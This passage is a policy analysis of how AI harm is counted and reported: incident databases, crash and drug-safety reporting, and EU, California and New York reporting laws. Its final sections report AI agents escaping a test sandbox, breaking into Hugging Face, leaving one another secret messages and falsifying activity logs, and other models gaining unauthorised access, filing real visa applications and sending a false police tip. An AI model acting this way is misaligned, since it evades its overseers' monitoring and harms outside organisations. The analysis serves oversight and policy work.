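Harm from AI could be recognised sooner than these earlier harms because AI leaves digital records. Sleggs and Wagner had to reconstruct dead miners' lives by talking to their relatives, while a chatbot company can know exactly what a user asked and what the chatbot replied. But somebody has to examine the records, and NASA's ozone team had the right data for months before they trusted it. Outsiders also need access. When an asbestos manufacturer refused to let the American doctor Irving Selikoff see its records, he used a trade union's list of insulation workers instead, and found asbestosis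 in 339 of 392. Chatbot users have no union that could supply such a list. Records also need to be kept for a long time. Newhouse and Thompson traced mesothelioma to asbestos in 1965 using pathology files that one London hospital had kept since 1917. A company that deletes conversations after a few months, often for good privacy reasons, would make a study like that impossible.

Researchers need records of outcomes as well as records of use. The asbestos researchers knew who had died but not who had breathed the dust. With AI the position is roughly reversed, since companies hold the conversations while hospitals, banks and schools hold the records of what happened to people afterwards. Graham could estimate the toll of Vioxx because a single health plan had records of both who had taken the drug and who had had a heart attack, but no organisation has both kinds of record for chatbots.

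The latency lacuna may apply even better to AI than to asbestos. A careful study of how a chatbot affects its users over a year takes perhaps another year to analyse and publish. By then the company has replaced the model several times, and it can truthfully say that the study describes an old version and that the new one is safer. An AI company can make this argument every few months, whereas asbestos companies could make it only every few decades.

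## What AI incident records can and cannot show

Most AI companies have no legal duty to report the harm their products cause, so the best-known counts of AI harm come from news stories, which two public databases collect. A legislature that wanted regulation of AI as a whole to take effect only after observed harm would have little other data to rely on.

### Two databases built from the news

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs. Editors group the articles about one event into a single numbered incident, and by mid-2026 they had recorded 1,460 incidents. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database exists to make similar incidents less likely. For that purpose, a good description of each failure matters more than a complete count.

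The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Editors judge whether the system played a part using a loose version of the courts' "but for" test, but they do not investigate whether the allegation is true. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, editors record a case in which a bank employee stops a customer from wiring money to a criminal using a cloned voice, but usually not one in which a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down.

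The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the other database, which is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly cause harm; and everything else. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents, over six times as many as the AI Incident Database, along with 5,312 hazards.

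Double counting explains part of that gap. The software collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases remained.

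AI incident records also depend on who supplies the reports. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's entries by May 2024, and that most of the leading sources were American or European newspapers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found no child's own account. Every account came from a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company.

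Journalists nevertheless use the totals to measure danger. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The count may have risen because AI became more dangerous, because more people used it, or because reporters and volunteers paid more attention. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so growth in AI coverage could account for the whole rise.

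Individual failures may also attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI. It suggests that this effect probably outweighs the extra publicity, but offers no measurement. Totals for past years also change because editors keep adding old cases, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains. A trigger tied to the 2024 total could therefore be met in 2026 without any new incidents.

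The database can also prompt the kind of news coverage it draws on. In early 2026 Atherton wrote on its blog that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. In Agarwal and Nene's data, the Guardian was the newspaper the database drew on most.

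### Checking the news against crash reports

California offers a rare chance to compare news coverage with an official count. Companies that test driverless cars there must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AI Incident Database month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper calls this 85 months, though the dates span 74.) The database never recorded more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the DMV received as many as 22 collision reports.

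A correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 (they move in opposite directions) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). The correlation between the news count and collisions was 0.123, so changes in the news count could account for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in collisions. Journalists may have been slow to report, so the researchers also shifted the news series by up to six months. The highest correlation, 0.199, came from a two-month shift and could still be due to chance.

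They then tried a coarser comparison. Health agencies with poor data often describe an epidemic by its phase, and Abraham and colleagues defined six phases for AI harms:

- no evidence that the harm has occurred
- rare
- expanding rapidly
- widespread and uncontrolled
- widespread but contained
- rare because safeguards work

A set of rules assigned each month a phase, once from the news and once from the collision reports. The two agreed in 15.3 percent of months, but labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have agreed in 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

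κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On this test, the researchers could learn almost nothing from the news about the phase that the official reports indicated.

The test is a little harsh. The news had no incidents in 46 months, which put those months in the first phase. California had at least one collision every month, so the labels could not have matched in any of those 46. In the other 39 months they matched 13 times, against about eight expected by chance, which is still poor. The database's driverless-car category is also broader than California's. It includes crashes in other states, crashes of Teslas with a human driver in charge, and a 2017 case in which the navigation app Waze sent motorists towards wildfires. Some of the mismatch comes from comparing different things, but a legislator relying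 on the database would have the same difficulty.

News counts can be badly misleading, as they were for the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month to the DMV, and that number fell to nearly zero. But the news-based measure rose slightly over the next six months because the crash drew so much coverage. A regulatory trigger based on that measure would have come closer to being met after Cruise had stopped operating its cars.

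Adjusting for mileage makes the news count only slightly more informative. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or about 1.7 per million miles. The count stayed flat while the rate gradually fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents resulted from more driving rather than more dangerous driving. They may be right, but a fall of this size would often occur by chance.

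The researchers conclude that software cannot determine the phase from news alone and that expert panels should do it. To show how, they read the database's reports and picked out Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as turning points. This is much weaker evidence than the comparison with the DMV, because they already knew the industry's history. A fair test would give the reports to experts who did not know the outcome, which may be impossible for an event as famous as Cruise's exit.

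### Dating the rise of deepfakes

No agency counts deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues had no official figures to compare with news reports. They took 296 deepfake incidents recorded between March 2017 and September 2025 and tried to remove the effects of exposure and publicity. They measured exposure by the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. They measured publicity by the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". They then used a statistical model to predict each month's incidents from these two measures and the passage of time, and tracked how far the actual number differed from the prediction.

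Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. The adjusted signal rose about a year earlier, in March 2022, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. If that date is right, a trigger based on raw counts would have missed the first year of the change.

The March 2022 date is uncertain, though. The method finds breaks by looking back over the whole series, so nobody could have detected this one at the time. When the researchers changed how quickly stars lost their weight, the break fell anywhere from September 2021 to February 2022. When they let the method find more breaks, the high-risk period began in January 2023, at the same time as the surge in raw counts. They attribute the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared on GitHub in 2023. The finding that deepfake incidents became more common and stayed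 that way holds in all these variations, but the year of advance warning does not.

GitHub stars are also a poor substitute for miles because they don't show how often people used a tool and they leave out commercial services. In the last eight months of the data, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most ever. The figure adjusted for stars was still close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had fallen or the number of stars had simply grown faster.

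Sparse data also affects their analysis of 22 policies. A large drop in the signal followed TikTok's August 2020 rules against deepfakes, while the EU AI Act and other broad measures had no clear effect. The researchers infer that rules work where a platform can enforce them. This is reasonable, but the database recorded about one deepfake incident every three months in 2020, and the comparison covered three months on either side of TikTok's change.

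### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the crash comparison, identify four problems with raw incident counts. Analysts define incidents differently, so their totals aren't comparable. Raw counts don't show whether a product is more dangerous or just more popular. People mistake a lack of data for a lack of harm. Underreporting distorts totals more than trends, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate trends.

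The method requires the analyst to first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. If exposure rises and harm per use falls, the method classes the trend as "mitigating", even though total harm may still be growing. If exposure and harm per use both rise, the trend is "escalating".

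The evidence for each estimate is ranked in tiers. The best comes directly from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. The second tier combines partial sources. News databases supply a minimum, since the true harm cannot be smaller than what journalists have found. If neither is possible, experts can suggest a range. If the range is too wide or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. Each result depends on two estimates and is only as reliable as the weaker one.

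| Question | Harm | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US driverless-car crashes, 2024 to 2025 | 537 to 1,021 | 57 million to 187 million miles | Mitigating: 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles |
| Harmful chatbot replies to US users about suicide or self-harm, 2024 to 2025 | 2.4 million to 4 million | 4 million to 12 million conversations | Mitigating: 60% to 33% of conversations |
| Data breaches at large financial firms from AI-enabled attacks, 2023–24 to 2024–25 | Unknown | Unknown, probably rising | Unclassifiable |
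| US victims of deepfake investment scams, 2024 to 2025 | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |
| US wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition | Unknown | Rising | Unclassifiable |

Driverless-car crashes nearly doubled in a year, but miles driven more than tripled, so crashes per mile fell. A regulatory trigger based on total crashes would still have moved much closer to firing.

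In the chatbot case, a harmful reply is one that encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week and applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure for signs of suicidal planning. Based on OpenAI's tests, they assumed that 60 percent of replies were inadequate until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year. By their estimate, inadequate replies rose 1.7-fold while conversations showing those signs tripled.

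This result is less solid than the one for cars. The harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the share of inadequate replies, so the improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's grading of its own models on deliberately challenging conversations. The calculation also assumes that Gemini and Character.AI improved at the same pace. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. Allowing for rough errors in each estimate, they give a 59 percent probability that the trend is mitigating and 32 percent that it is unclassifiable.

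The annual totals also don't show how the weekly number of inadequate replies changed during 2025. On the same assumptions, chatbots gave about 31,000 inadequate replies a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. The total for 2025 was high because use kept growing for seven months before the replies improved. A trigger that compared annual totals in January 2026 would have fired after the weekly number had already fallen back to about its January 2024 level.

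The news databases would have been almost useless for this question. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but those twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. One of the twelve covered OpenAI's announcement about its users, and another covered an assessment of harmful chatbot characters.

The method failed completely for attacks on banks. Data from the telecoms company Verizon show breaches at large financial firms falling from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. No source records which attackers used AI, and firms rarely disclose failed attacks, so exposure to attacks is also unknown.

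For deepfake investment scams, the FBI's count of complaints mentioning AI began only with 2025, so there is no earlier count to compare it with. The news database had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, and the 2025 entries might represent anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims. For wrongful arrests in 2024, the database's six entries implied between 15 and 71 cases, while the American Civil Liberties Union had documented two.

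Mengesha and colleagues could classify trends only where a company or regulator can see the technology in use. Without that information, no one can tell from a count of victims whether deepfake scams are becoming more convincing or just more common, and a government would respond differently to each.

### US crash reporting

The driverless-car figures exist because of NHTSA's 2021 reporting order. Manufacturers were already reporting some deaths and injuries, but NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that those reports did not identify cars with automated driving, came in only quarterly, and covered only cases in which someone had alleged a defect. As a result, the agency could attribute almost none of the harm from automated driving to its cause.

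NHTSA's order required named companies to report crashes in which an automated system had been operating within the previous 30 seconds. They now have five days to report the most serious ones. The agency estimates that compliance takes the companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate national mileage to calculate a crash rate. They used a trade association's totals, milestones that Waymo had announced, and two figures for Waymo's share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. Using either share alone gives a 2025 crash rate of about 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles. Both are below the 2024 rate of 9.4, so the estimated rate fell whichever share is used.

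The definition of a reportable crash also changed partway through the comparison. Since 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. The 2025 count may therefore be too low to compare with 2024. But the change would explain the whole improvement only if it removed about 740 crashes from the count, more than half of those that would have happened in the rest of the year. Driverless cars probably became safer per mile, though by less than the reported improvement.

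Crash counts for driver-assistance systems, which require a human to stay alert, are harder to use. Private owners drive most of these cars. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data may learn of a crash almost immediately, while one whose cars don't may never hear of it unless the owner calls. The company with better monitoring then reports more crashes. A law that tightened the rules for whichever manufacturer reported the most crashes would give manufacturers a reason to monitor their cars less.

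### Drug-safety reporting and its undercount

Medicine has a much longer history of harm reporting than AI. After thalidomide, many countries set up systems for reporting drug side effects. In the United States, drug companies must tell the FDA about serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning of them, but doctors and patients report voluntarily.

Most drug side effects never reach the regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reported reactions with the number found by a more thorough search. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions went unreported. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 percent. If only 6 percent of cases are reported, the delay formula implies that a trigger is reached about four doublings after the true harm reaches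 the threshold, even when every report names the right drug.

Drug regulators cope with this partly by treating reports as a reason to investigate, as they did with RotaShield, and not as a measure of how often a drug does harm. They have also stopped relying on reports alone. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a system that could, by 2012, search the health records of 100 million patients. The system, also called Sentinel but unrelated to the fraud database, leaves the records with insurers and hospitals, which all run the same program from the FDA and return summary figures. An analyst can then compare patients on one drug with similar patients on another, whether or not any doctor suspected a problem. This is active surveillance, because the regulator looks for cases instead of waiting for reports.

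After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the decades-old alternative. The agency checked insurance records through a pilot version of its Sentinel system and announced in 2012 that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. The reports had exaggerated the danger, probably because doctors already expected bleeding from warfarin and had stopped reporting it. A later study of older Americans, which allowed for more differences between the patients, found that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain but more in the gut, which the first search had missed.

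News coverage of AI probably has the same bias as doctors' reports about dabigatran when the drug was new. Reporters are more likely to cover bad medical advice from a chatbot than the same advice from an ordinary website. Their reports therefore cannot show which source harms more people. A comparison like the dabigatran study would need chatbot users and website users in one set of records.

### What a working system needs

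Crash reporting and drug surveillance each contain parts that AI incident records lack, although neither is complete.

| Part | US driverless cars | US prescription drugs | Chatbots and cloned voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard definition of a reportable harm | Yes, narrowed in 2025 | Yes | Several that conflict |
| A duty on companies to report | Yes | Yes | For few companies and harms |
| Exposure data | Mileage, in California | Prescriptions | Held by the companies, if anyone |
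| A search for unreported cases | Police and insurance records | Sentinel | Occasional surveys |
| A comparison group | Human drivers | Patients on other drugs | Rarely available |

Exposure data would be the easiest missing data to collect for chatbots. The companies already count their users and conversations, and OpenAI has published enough for outsiders to attempt a national estimate. If every large chatbot company published monthly figures by country, using one definition of a harmful reply, researchers would no longer have to assume that OpenAI's rivals resemble it. An outside body would need to check samples of the conversations, since each company would otherwise be judging its own chatbot's replies.

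Cloned voices and deepfakes need a different solution, because no company sees more than a fraction of the calls. A regular survey could ask people whether they had received such a call and whether they had lost money, which would measure both exposure and harm. Some victims would still not recognise a cloned voice, so analysts would also need the evidence on criminals' seized computers.

Records of near misses would add information about attempts that failed. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points to aviation, where crews can report mistakes confidentially. NASA runs the reporting system, separately from the agency that punishes pilots, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Abraham and colleagues suggest similar legal protection for AI companies that disclose near misses. Banks could contribute too, because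 they know which suspicious transfers they stopped, though not always whether AI was involved.

Incident counts are also hard to compare when the definition of a reportable harm changes. AI products change every few months, so a regulator will have to revise that definition, as NHTSA did in 2025. For a year after each revision, it could have companies count cases under both the old definition and the new one. Analysts would then know how much of any fall in reported cases came from the new definition.

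## What current AI laws require to be reported

A few AI companies have a legal duty to report harm. The EU AI Act places one duty on providers of high-risk systems and another on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, also requires reporting, as will New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act from January 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI system escapes its controls.

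| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that provide the systems | Developers of the most powerful models | Developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model | As in California |
| What they report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | As in California |
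| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

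### The European Union's two duties

Both EU duties use the definition in Article 3(49), which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) quote in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
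- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses don't count.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, according to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 73* page. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that a provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, and that the authorities may order measures such as a recall within seven days of receiving the report. Since the EU amended the Act in 2026, some reports go to the European Commission's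 AI Office instead of a national authority, according to the Commission's *Article 73* page.

The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 applies to little so far. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The bank still lists the Commission's guidance on incident reporting as a draft.

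Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't set a number of days. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of between two and 15 days. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which is not one of the results listed in the Act's definition of a serious incident, Article 3(49).

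### California and New York

California's definition is longer and, in most respects, narrower. Under the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
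- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

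The words "single incident" exclude large losses that add up over many small incidents. If criminals used a model to commit 200,000 separate frauds of $10,000 each, victims would lose $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold.

Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can report too. The office must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The duty to report applies to every developer above the computing threshold, but the fines apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

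An early version of New York's law tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The final version, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, adopts California's definition, though the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it differs from California's law in other ways. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Only large developers can be fined, up to $3 million for a repeat violation. They must also file a statement naming their main owners and pay the new office's costs. Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta.

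### Duties that begin after harm

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. But a provider has nothing to report until one of the harms in Article 3(49) has occurred, and most of California's definition of a reportable incident also requires actual harm. Like any other harm trigger, these duties can fail because someone has to notice the harm and connect it to AI before the company has to report it.

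A reporting deadline shortens only the lag in reporting. In the earlier example where a trigger fires 5.8 years late, cutting that lag from six months to 15 days would make the trigger fire about five and a half months sooner. A higher reporting rate would reduce the delay much more, but a law cannot raise the rate for harms outside its definition or harms the company never hears about.

None of these laws would have brought the grandmother's $9,000 loss to a regulator's attention. Nobody died, and the loss was far below $1 billion. Voice cloning isn't on the EU's high-risk list, and a company that makes only voice software would probably not use enough computing power for the American laws to apply.

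Reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company discovers an incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Most of the delay came before any deadline would have started. California would not have required a report anyway, because the tip injured nobody.

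Some reporting duties apply before any harm occurs. California's deception category requires only an increased risk. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal for these summaries. New York's law also requires such summaries. Officials could learn from them about a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet, but they cover only the catastrophic risks that each company chooses to assess.

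### Ten incidents, eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules of this kind catch the incidents they should. Their procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response draws on rules from health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. Its criteria, in order, ask:

1. whether AI was a cause
2. whether an exclusion applies, such as one for military use
3. whether AI helped with a weapon of mass destruction, a model's weights escaped or a developer lost control, any of which calls for escalation at once
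4. whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case assessors judge them together
5. what kind of harm occurred, and how severe it was on a five-level scale
6. whether containing the incident requires several countries to cooperate
7. whether irreversible damage in one country would affect others
8. whether a near miss revealed a weakness that could affect other systems or countries

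Assessors either escalate an incident, send an alert about it to other countries, or discard it. Except in the emergencies covered by the third criterion, escalation normally requires harm at level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") and a need for cross-border cooperation.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok produced sexualised images on a mass scale | Escalate |
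| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a violent user | Discard |
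| Russian military intelligence ran fake news campaigns | Escalate |
| Russian websites fed propaganda into chatbots' training data | Escalate |

The discarded cases show how much the opening questions affect whether a case is counted. The ricin case, a possible poison attack, failed the causation test because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In the OpenAI case, the company's systems had flagged a user's conversations before the user carried out a school shooting, but Gomez and colleagues treated AI's role as a missed chance to detect the danger rather than as a cause.

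Two of the escalations look questionable. The Grok images and the psychological harm scored no higher than level 3 in any category, which should not have been enough for escalation under the framework's own rule. Gomez and colleagues note that regulators clearly treated both harms as severe, but admit that the framework cannot add up scores across categories. They also acknowledge that ten incidents are a small sample and that other assessors might have judged them differently. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and scored them.

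They read the EU and Californian laws in light of the test and identified four design patterns that would cause regulators to miss incidents, but they did not run the ten incidents through either set of rules.

AI laws often require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the danger is visible much earlier. A developer might see its model help someone make a biological weapon without ever learning what that person did next. The only exception Gomez and colleagues found is California's deception category. They would require a report before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox.

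Current AI laws also tend to assess each incident separately. SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together, and the EU AI Act mentions harm that spreads at scale without saying how to detect it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on computer failures in finance, requires firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. Under a similar rule, the 200,000 frauds in the example might count as one incident.

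Some legal thresholds are also impossible to test in practice. Before a company can report a breach of fundamental rights, it has to know which obligations apply, what would breach each one, and how the breach would appear in its data. California's thresholds are easy to test but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users but falls below both the 50-casualty and the $1 billion thresholds. DORA again falls between these extremes, with several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, a failure lasting more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

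Finally, existing rules are built around events, so they miss standing conditions such as a slow decline in users' mental health.

SB 53's reporting duty covers a theft of model weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues write that the law also covers thefts that lead to property damage, but that wording appears in its whistleblower protections. Their criticism is stronger because the reporting duty is narrower than they describe.

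Gomez and colleagues trace the four patterns to gaps in data and definitions. Triggers depend on definitions of what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, and those definitions depend on data, meaning what somebody is able to observe. A gap in either one disables the triggers. For example, there is no agreed severity scale for emotional dependence on a chatbot, so no level of dependence can set off a trigger. Better definitions would not have been enough to detect the Russian campaigns, which intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered from outside. Gomez and colleagues say that AI companies would not have seen the pattern even if they had all pooled their data. They conclude that definitions and data must be in place before triggers can work.

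The argument for compulsory reporting is that developers hold the data, so they are usually the only people who can see a danger before it causes harm. They also have the least incentive to report it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI then disclosed its role publicly.

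The officials who administer California's law said it did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. He was plainly right about most of the definition, since nobody had died or been injured and nobody had suggested damage close to $1 billion.

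The deception category is harder to rule out. Later in August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. That looks like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, although KQED wrote that the law excludes this kind of test. It is harder to say whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the law gives no way to measure that. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, omits the deception category from its summary of the reporting duty. Snow had also testified before the researchers published their findings.

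The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the state did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Lofgren told the site she did not regret opposing that bill.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but legal commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the incident arguably falls outside Article 3(49), because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers also argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

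OpenAI's notification led the AI Office to look into the incident, even though the duty to notify was unclear. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. California's attorney general has also announced an investigation, but the incident was already in the news, so he did not need a report under SB 53 to learn about it.

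Reporting does not guarantee a full explanation. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine events from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation.

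The publicity led other companies to look for similar events. Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three previously undisclosed cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In a later case, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It has since apologised. According to Fischer and Presta, no such breakout had clearly met the American states' definition by the end of November.

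### Federal demands and voluntary practices

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents. Hoefer, who describes these steps, mentions no statute or penalty behind the demand.

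In mid-October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and compromises the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also define a control near miss, an event that creates a foreseeable risk of such an incident, and offer companies ways to share both with the government.

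The federal definition avoids much of the circularity in the state laws. In 2026 an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Hoefer thinks the episode closely fits the federal definition. It would fall far short of what companies must report in California or New York. However, the law does not require companies to follow the federal practices.

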